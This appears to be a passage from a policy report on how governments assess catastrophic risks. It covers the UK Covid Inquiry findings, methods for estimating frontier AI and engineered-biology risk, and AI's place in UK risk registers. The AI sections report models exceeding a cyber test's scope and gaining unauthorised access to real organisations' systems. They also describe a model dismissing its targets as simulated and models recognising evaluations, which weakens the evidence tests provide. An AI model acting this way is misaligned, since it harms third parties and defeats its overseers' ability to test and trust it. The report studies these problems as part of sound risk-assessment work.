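The Netherlands also uses categories but shows more of the grades used to produce them. For its 2022 government-wide risk analysis, a network of Dutch research institutes assessed scenarios against six national interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Analysts graded each scenario on several criteria under these headings before combining the grades. Readers can therefore see when a scenario would kill few people but do serious damage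 to political stability by undermining elections. In early Dutch assessments, analysts also recalculated the ranking with different weights to represent people who care more about, say, the environment than the economy. If a risk stays near the top under every set of weights, ministers have less need to decide which set is right.

None of the three methods can make up for missing evidence. If nobody knows whether an event happens once in 100 years or once in 10,000, a Swiss frequency estimate will be as uncertain as a British score, and its extra precision may make that uncertainty harder to see.

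### What the COVID-19 Inquiry found

COVID-19 was the most serious test the UK process has faced. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, identified five major flaws in how the government had assessed risk:

- It relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely that scenario was.
- It planned to cope with the disease's effects more than to stop the disease from spreading.
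- It did not adequately consider how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause others.
- It underestimated long-term problems such as poor health, and their effect on vulnerable people.
- It did not connect the assessment closely enough to a plan, so it neglected capabilities such as large-scale testing and contact tracing.

The first flaw is clearest in the worst-case scenarios themselves. Before 2020 the government had only two for human infectious disease.

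| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease | Casualties from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The health department had based the second scenario on SARS, which caused a fairly small outbreak in 2002–2003. The death tolls in the two scenarios differed several thousandfold, and COVID-19's fell between them. No scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. The Inquiry called this omission a "fundamental error" and rejected the claim that such a pandemic was unforeseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people.

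A 2018 briefing for the health secretary shows another weakness of using a single scenario. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave the worst case as 750,000 deaths. The deadliest of the three, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain. The briefing therefore paired the frequency of all influenza pandemics with the death toll of an exceptionally bad one, and readers could easily have taken the 3 per cent as the chance of 750,000 deaths.

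Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach to the Inquiry, saying that it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that the system aimed to identify capabilities that people could quickly adapt. Writing several pandemic scenarios would also have taken more staff than the secretariat had. The argument about adaptability is strong in principle, but it works only if the chosen scenario calls for the right capabilities. An influenza plan that treats widespread infection as inevitable, for example, gives no reason to build a large contact-tracing service.

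The Inquiry also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood. It agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had told the government in 2021 that likelihood was too hard to estimate confidently across all risks to be the main basis for priorities. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill thought the government had acted slowly in early 2020 because it focused on how likely the worst case was, and too little on what would probably happen. A range of scenarios that includes a central estimate would help with both problems.

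The findings also covered Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose governments had largely copied the UK method. The Scottish assessment of 2018 mainly replaced UK population figures with Scottish ones. Scaling a UK death toll to Scotland's population does not account for whether Scots are older, sicker or further from a hospital. Wales had no national risk register of its own before the pandemic, but now has a classified one that adapts the UK risks to Welsh conditions.

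### What the government has changed

The government made some changes before the Inquiry reported. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* describes how a Royal Academy of Engineering review, led by one of the university's engineers, influenced the 2023 register. The government made its pandemic scenario less specific to influenza, and in 2023 it added an analysis of linked risks to the classified assessment. It also now updates risks on a rolling basis instead of reassessing them all at once.

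In its January 2025 reply to the Inquiry, the UK government agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario, and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. It also promised to pilot, by 2026, an assessment method based on how well prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. In July 2025 the UK government (2025) reported that it had begun work on this pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering. By then it had also set up five expert advisory groups, with three more due by early 2026.

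The pilot could change priorities considerably. For water, officials would ask how many people the available tankers could supply, and for how long. If the tankers could supply 200,000 people for a week and the scenario involved a million people for a month, the gap would be a reason to act even if nobody could agree on the scenario's likelihood. But if officials ignored likelihood altogether, they could always imagine a disaster that exceeds the country's capacity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended assessing vulnerability alongside likelihood for acute risks, including how well existing safeguards work and how quickly a crisis could develop. Using both measures seems better than relying on either alone.

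Progress on multiple scenarios has been slow. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing its method, partly to consider using several scenarios for each risk, and it plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. That is six years after the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. The Cabinet Office says its approach to pandemics now includes all five routes of transmission, but the public matrix still has only one point for a pandemic.

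The government has moved faster in testing its preparations. In 2026 a dedicated "red team" challenged officials' claims about 23 response capabilities, the first time the government had used one for this assessment. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office also tried out independent panels that will examine plans for the largest emergencies. These reforms address the fifth flaw the Inquiry identified more directly than the first, because they check whether plans would work in the scenarios officials have already chosen.

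### Why global catastrophes can drop out

A short assessment period makes rare events look negligible. The corrected estimate for a pandemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 is once in 877 years, or 0.114 per cent a year. The same event would receive three different scores depending on the period:

| Period | Chance of at least one | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.6% | 2 |
| 20 years | 2.3% | 3 |
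| 100 years | 10.8% | 4 |

If every risk were assessed over the same period, lengthening that period would raise all the likelihoods but change the ranking of the risks much less. The period matters most where officials use a fixed cut-off. Before COVID-19, according to the Inquiry, a scenario had to meet a minimum likelihood to enter the assessment. A disaster expected once in 10,000 years has only a 0.05 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, so it could fall below the cut-off even if it would kill a large share of the population.

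Until 2019 the government produced a five-year assessment of domestic emergencies and a separate 20-year assessment of wider security risks. It then merged them into one assessment that covers the next two to five years. The shorter period suits planners, who have to decide which equipment to buy and which staff to train in the next few years and can check a five-year estimate against current evidence. A 20-year estimate of cyber attacks, for example, would depend on technology that does not exist yet. The separate analysis of chronic risks covers a longer period, but it deals with gradual problems and gives no probabilities. A sudden catastrophe with a small yearly chance therefore does not fit easily into either document.

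Leaving out extremes has a similar effect on impact. The reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely variations so that planning is proportionate. No health service could keep enough beds for the worst imaginable pandemic, and a plan based on one might be so expensive that ministers would ignore it. But the excluded variations can account for much of the expected harm. Suppose that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The expected tolls are 500 and 10,000, so a planner who excludes the second version leaves out about 95 per cent of the expected deaths.

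General capabilities, such as stockpiles and trained response teams, often still help in a national emergency larger than the one planned for, because other countries can send fuel, engineers and medicines. In a global catastrophe, those countries would need the same resources themselves. A plan that relies on imported food or foreign repair crews could therefore fail completely in an event only somewhat worse than its scenario, and a matrix that scores each country's losses separately would not show this risk.

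## How risks from frontier AI and engineered biology are estimated

Historians have recorded hundreds of epidemics, so researchers can estimate how often a severe one occurs. Frontier technologies have no comparable record. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and no pandemic is known to have begun with an engineered pathogen.

A clean record is only weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p and stays the same, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of p that would make such a run of luck only 5 per cent likely:

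p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Scientists have engineered genes for about 50 years, which gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent a year for an engineered pandemic. Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, so the limit for an AI catastrophe is 53 per cent a year. Hardly anyone thinks the chance is that high, but the record alone can't rule it out. The formula also assumes that the technology stays the same, and both are changing quickly.

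Near misses provide a small part of the missing evidence. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

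Such incidents are difficult to turn into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only 141,000 transcripts from tests where internet access seemed possible and found three cases, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test the rate was about one in five. The rates differ because in most transcripts the model had neither a hacking task nor a route to the internet. An assessor needs to know how often models will have both in ordinary use, which is much harder to count.

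### Capability tests

A capability test measures what an AI system can do when someone asks it to. Testers give a model a set of tasks, software tools and a limit on time or money, and the result is usually a success rate. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems in fields including cyber attacks, chemistry and biology.

To assess the risk of cyber attacks, AISI builds "ranges", simulated company networks that the model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest range in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

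AISI's cyber range test is strong evidence of a rapid advance, but it does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have made the models more dangerous than they were in the test.

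In the UN's terms, a capability test measures part of the hazard, but not exposure or vulnerability. It is like knowing how much ammonia a tank holds but not where the tank stands. This is one reason people can accept the same scores and disagree about the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the threat from an earlier Mythos model. The sceptics pointed out that an OpenAI model with similar scores on many tests had caused much less alarm.

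Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded the faster trend. The UK's national assessment considers attacks over the next two years, so a capability measured at the start of that period could be a poor guide by the end.

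### From test scores to harm in biology

In biology, an AI model can score well on a test without being of much practical help. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and their partners reported results from a test of difficult questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities.

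Answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, where beginners spill things, contaminate samples and misjudge what they see. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models help with laboratory work. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

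The trial offers limited reassurance about the models of mid-2025. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Today's models are also much more capable, and the results of a trial that takes months to run and analyse will always apply to older models.

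The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The experts also noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

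Evaluators often report that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, so the company strengthened its safeguards. A model meets the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) also stated its conclusion in words, judging it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR based this on its own tests and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

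Verdicts such as "we cannot rule it out" are useful for deciding whether to add a safeguard, but they are not probabilities of harm. That wording could describe a 2 per cent or a 60 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and an assessor needs to know which it is to compare the risk from AI with the risk from floods.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so test results may not reflect its behaviour in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

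Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, meaning that it would misbehave in one in five situations like those in the test. If the model behaves well in 100 runs, the assessor can dismiss the concern, because an unsafe model would have less than a one in a billion chance of doing so. But suppose an unsafe model would classify 96 of the 100 runs as likely tests and always behave well in those. Only the other four runs are informative, and an unsafe model has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of behaving well in all four. The assessor's estimate that the model is unsafe then falls only from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

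This is a pessimistic assumption, since a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), examines Anthropic's own audit of the same model. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct the results for it.

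When a model thinks it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad results do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to recreate the situation from the incident in AISI's cyber test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly concludes that tests before release are necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

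### Threat scenarios

To build a threat scenario, analysts start with a harm and work out the steps that would lead to it, as in a fault tree for a leaking tank. They need to know who might cause the harm, what tools that person or group would use and what obstacles they would face. This gives analysts a list of conditions that must all hold for the harm to occur, which shows where a safeguard would help, even without numerical estimates.

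Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on an earlier Mythos model, first sets out a threat model and specific pathways to harm, then examines the evidence, including whether the model could keep secrets or reason in ways that people cannot read. If every pathway requires a capability that the model lacks, the risk is low however the model tends to behave. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so analysts must then rely more on evidence about the model's tendencies and on safeguards outside it.

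Scenarios work poorly when analysts fail to imagine a pathway to harm. They can also lead analysts to overestimate a risk, because each added detail makes a scenario more vivid even though it makes the scenario less likely.

The best-known recent scenario in engineered biology concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are made from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA.

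In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. Their argument, which a technical report of about 300 pages sets out in detail, has four main steps:

- Researchers could probably make a mirror bacterium eventually, although this was at least a decade away.
- It could find enough food, because some nutrients have no handedness and engineers could adapt it to use others.
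- Immune systems in people, animals and plants would often fail to detect or destroy it, because they recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules.
- Viruses and many other natural enemies that keep bacteria in check could not attack it, so it could spread widely in the environment.

The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. It gave no overall probability. The evidence for each step comes from chemistry, immunology and ecology, because testing the risk directly would require creating the bacteria.

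Later replies have mostly concerned how certain the steps are and what to restrict. Sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium could grow fast enough on the limited food inside a body to cause serious disease. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that this work should be treated separately from creating mirror life. The molecules cannot reproduce, and they could be used in long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image cells.

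The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that builds proteins. It would help chemists make mirror-image drugs, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror cell. Whole mirror bacteria are an easier case. A ban on them is sensible even if the danger is fairly unlikely, because they offer few benefits that mirror molecules could not provide and nobody could recall them after a release.

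### Asking experts and forecasters

Expert elicitation turns people's judgement into probabilities. Researchers ask a group of informed people a precise question, and may let them compare reasons and revise their answers. The results show a typical answer and how much the participants disagree.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The table shows the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

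| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The specialists and superforecasters argued for months, but their views hardly moved closer together. Specialists know more about the technology, though people who think a danger is serious are also more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have good records on events that happen often enough to be scored, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

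Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI, but the institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the shorter-term questions was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk, so these results do not show which group's estimates in the table are more reliable.

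The wording of a survey question can change risk estimates substantially. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and its partners, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a version that counted only cases where people could not control AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Many respondents had probably never worked out a number before the survey.

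Narrower questions can produce more usable results. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the SecureBio questions. Most expected no model to do so until after 2030, but tests with the question-writers showed that o3 already had.

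Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold without their knowing. The Active Site trial is a reason for caution, however, because high scores on those questions did not lead to clear gains for novices. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back to about 0.4 per cent. The comparison between 1.5 and 0.4 per cent is probably more reliable than either number, since an expert who is too pessimistic about one is likely to be too pessimistic about the other.

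### The survey on hazards that could escalate

UNDRR has used expert judgement to assess which hazards on its list could grow into a global catastrophe. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of about a tenth of the world's population or a change in humanity's long-term course. It draws on a literature review, two online consultations and 254 responses to a survey of specialists in all eight hazard types.

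For each of the 302 hazards then on the list, the researchers calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict agreed that it could, giving a score of 100 per cent. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 people saying yes and 39 saying no. The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols;
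- deadly pandemics;
- antimicrobial resistance;
- harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter;
- radiation agents;
- infrastructure disruption;
- hazards of the "internet of things";
- international armed conflict;
- environmental degradation from conflict.

The scores measure agreement rather than likelihood, so a hazard that every specialist considers barely possible would score 100 per cent. A score could also rest on as few as five answers, the minimum the researchers required. A hazard with five yes votes out of five would rank above one with 38 out of 40. Even if only 55 per cent of all specialists agreed, there would be a 5 per cent chance of all five respondents voting yes.

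Some results suggest that respondents interpreted "escalate" loosely. Algal blooms poison seafood and kill fish, but it is hard to see how they could kill 800 million people. The list is better evidence of which hazards specialists expect to spread between systems than of which could end a civilisation.

Respondents also named two important omissions, climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards, for example when someone uses AI to design a pathogen. They proposed using this finding in the revision of UNDRR's hazard list, which was then under way. The revised list of 2025 still has no entry for AI.

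### A scenario as a chain of probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment combines the other methods. Analysts break a scenario into steps, use test results and expert judgement to estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. For example, an assessor might want to estimate the yearly chance that criminals use an AI system to cut off a city's water for a month. The numbers below are invented, and each probability applies only if all the previous steps have happened.

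| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group makes a serious attempt this year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It gets useful help from an AI system despite the safeguards | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| It breaks into the water company's network | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| It reaches the controls for pumps and treatment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The damage takes more than a month to repair | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
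| **All five** | **1 in 80,000** | **1 in 2,500** | **1 in 78** |

Each estimate is uncertain by only a factor of two in either direction, which would be impressive precision for such events, but the highest total is still 1,024 times the lowest. On the UK register's likelihood scale for attacks, that range extends from 1, the lowest score, to 3.

If the errors are independent, the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each low-to-high range covers 90 per cent of the plausible values and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. The 90 per cent range for the total is then 1 in 11,800 to 1 in 530. This range is much narrower, but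 its upper end is still about 22 times its lower end.

The average of the simulated values is about 1 in 1,600. This is higher than the central estimate because values above that estimate raise the average more than values below it reduce it. An assessor who multiplies five best guesses and ignores the uncertainty will therefore underestimate the expected risk by about a third.

It is also doubtful that the probabilities are independent for AI. A better model could help the attackers break in, find the controls and do lasting damage. If it doubled each of those three probabilities, the central estimate would rise eightfold, to about 1 in 310. AI capability is similar here to a common cause of failure in a nuclear plant, which disables several safety systems at once.

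People estimating long chains also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has already broken into the network is probably more skilled than the average group, so it has a better chance of reaching the controls. Using the average group's chance at every step makes the final estimate too low. The chain also covers only one route to the harm, and attackers who fail at one step can look for another route.

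SaferAI, a French non-profit, published some of the most detailed models of this kind in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its researchers built nine models of cyber attacks, dividing each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from each attack.

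SaferAI linked the risk model to measured AI capabilities by asking experts how much an AI system with a given score on two cyber tests would help an attacker. The experts gave estimates, compared their reasons and then revised the estimates. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, which let it cover many more questions than people had time to answer. In a Monte Carlo simulation that combined the estimates, AI increased the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks overall, but for different reasons in different scenarios.

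The risk model's main advantage is that other people can challenge each part of it. A bank with better data on successful break-ins can replace the model's estimate of them and keep the rest. The risk model's weakest part is the link between test scores and real attacks, for which there is little direct evidence. Simulated experts may also make the same errors, so a hundred of them can be much less informative than a hundred people. Once AI models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores can no longer show how much more dangerous the next AI model is.

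### The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. The Act defines such a risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The department and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, an American research organisation, runs for the department.

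*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards. It examines how each could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change over the next decade and what people could do about it. It considers four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of "human capability", which includes health and control over one's surroundings.

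| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen; incomplete records |
| Asteroid or comet with global effects | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood |
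| Severe pandemic | Human behaviour is raising the likelihood | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The researchers concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep rising. They expected the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall, and the risk from the other four to rise, but they could not confidently determine the size of the change for AI. Much of the danger they describe comes from AI making nuclear war, pandemics or climate change worse. Stauffer and colleagues hold a similar view.

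The table also shows why the researchers did not rank the six by probability. The supervolcano figure implies a 0.2 per cent chance over 30 years, and new research is unlikely to change it a hundredfold. An equally precise number for AI would look comparable but would be based on almost no evidence.

In their list of possible measures, the researchers described AI as "not applicable" under response and recovery because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. This is hard to accept, since all-hazards planning would help with several of the harms they mention, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

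The government published the assessment around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). RAND's contribution was the first stage. The Act also requires a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe, which would supplement the federal government's operational plans, and a national exercise to test that strategy. There is little public sign that either has happened. The assessment carries a note that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so it gives officials a common description of the risks but does not commit them to act on it.

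### Whether numerical estimates help

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. Evidence on new or poorly understood risks is too sparse, and they think even carefully structured expert surveys would deserve little confidence. The six hazards also arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They prefer to describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which shows where people could intervene and matches how most people think about danger.

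Critics of numerical estimates add that people can remember a figure and forget its caveats. A minister may recall "12 per cent", for example, but not that it was the median guess of a small group of specialists in 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly describes the evidence on loss of control and the disagreement among experts, but does not settle on a probability.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that governments judge probabilities even when they don't state them. A government that spends nothing on a danger has in effect treated its probability as very low, and if it calls the danger "unlikely", readers will interpret the word very differently. Numerical forecasts can be compared with what happens, as those about the Mathematical Olympiad were. SaferAI points out that nuclear power and other high-risk industries also moved from describing risks to quantifying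 them. The early estimates of total risk for nuclear power were unreliable, but the calculations still revealed weak points that engineers had neglected.

Both sides are partly right, because they have different uses for the estimates in mind. Estimates of single steps, such as how often an AI system's safeguards fail, can draw on real data and improve over time. A single estimate of the total risk of catastrophe from AI cannot yet be used to rank that risk against floods or heatwaves. Many decisions, however, require only a judgement of whether the risk is above some level.

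Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does £1 trillion of damage. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 50 million ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion), or 1 in 10,000. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 2022 tournament's estimates for an AI catastrophe come to about 1 in 3,600 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 610 for the specialists. Both groups should therefore support the safeguard, even though their estimates differ about sixfold. If it cost £500 million a year, the break-even point would be 1 in 1,000, and only the specialists' estimate would justify buying it.

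## Where frontier technologies fit in national risk frameworks

A government has to record a risk somewhere before officials can plan for it, even if experts disagree about how likely it is. Frontier AI is harder to place in a national risk register than flooding, because it can help a criminal break into a bank, change the labour market over decades, or act in ways its operators neither intended nor know how to stop. Engineered biology raises a similar problem, since the same methods can produce medicines and dangerous pathogens. Where a government puts these risks affects who is responsible for them, what the public can read about them, how officials score them and what anyone prepares for.

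### Five possible places

| Place | Owner | Publicity | Scoring | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute scenario in the national register | One lead department | Public summary, unless too sensitive | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | Response to a defined event |
| Chronic risk | Usually several departments | Full public entry | None in the UK | Long-term policy |
| Factor that changes existing risks | Owners of those risks | A few lines in other entries | Changes existing scores | Changes to existing plans |
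| Specialist register | One department | The department decides | The department's own method | Mostly within that department |
| Legal duty on developers | The company, with a regulator checking | Whatever the law requires | Often the company's own thresholds | Safeguards and incident reports |

An acute scenario demands the most from officials, who have to describe a specific event, estimate its likelihood and impact, and list what a response would need. According to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), each risk in the UK's classified assessment has a lead department that owns and manages it. It is therefore clear which department has to explain a failed response.

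If AI is treated as a factor in other risks, departments can use knowledge they already have. For example, the officials responsible for cyber attack scenarios are well placed to judge how much AI helps attackers. But no one is then responsible for a harm that does not appear in any existing scenario, and harms that nobody has seen before are the most likely to be missed in this way.

A specialist risk register lets experts use methods that suit their subject, and it can be public or secret. The UK Health Security Agency assessed health risks using techniques from the classified national assessment and published the results, while the science department has not published its AI risk register. A legal duty to assess risks shifts much of the work to developers, who know their systems best but have a financial interest in concluding that the risks are low.

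A government can include a frontier technology in several parts of its risk framework at once. The UK already treats AI as a chronic risk and as a factor in other risks, and has a specialist register for it. Ministers are also considering new legal duties. The UK has no known acute risk scenario for loss of control over AI.

### AI in the UK's risk documents

The 2023 register was the first to include AI, according to Tech Monitor, which also reported accusations that ministers did not know how to respond to the dangers. The fullest public treatment came two years later in the UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis, which has a chapter on AI. The chapter concentrates on frontier AI and covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child abuse images, lost jobs, lower tax revenue and rising energy use. It lists only two longer-term uncertainties: how many jobs AI will displace or create,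 and whether countries will start an AI arms race.

The chapter's opening definition mentions that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but the chapter has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. Its diagram links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both cases a person uses AI to do harm.

The chapter is also getting old. The UK Government describes the whole analysis as a snapshot in time, which matters more for AI than for soil or an ageing population. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's September statement to Parliament, reports that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably finish in AISI's tests was doubling every five months. At that rate, the length would have grown about sevenfold in the 14 months after the government published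 the chapter.

The 2026 register treats AI mainly as a factor that worsens other risks. The UK government explains in its guide that AI can make cyber attacks faster, more efficient and easier for unskilled attackers to launch. Whenever officials update the register, the owners of acute risks must produce evidence of how chronic risks such as AI make those acute risks worse. This rule is useful because it forces every department to consider AI. But the public documents do not show how much AI changed any score, so outsiders cannot check how well departments followed the rule.

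The register's additions can show whether loss of control is now an acute scenario. The guide describes seven new risks:

- digital resilience failure;
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure;
- other disruption to data infrastructure;
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure;
- interference in democracy;
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

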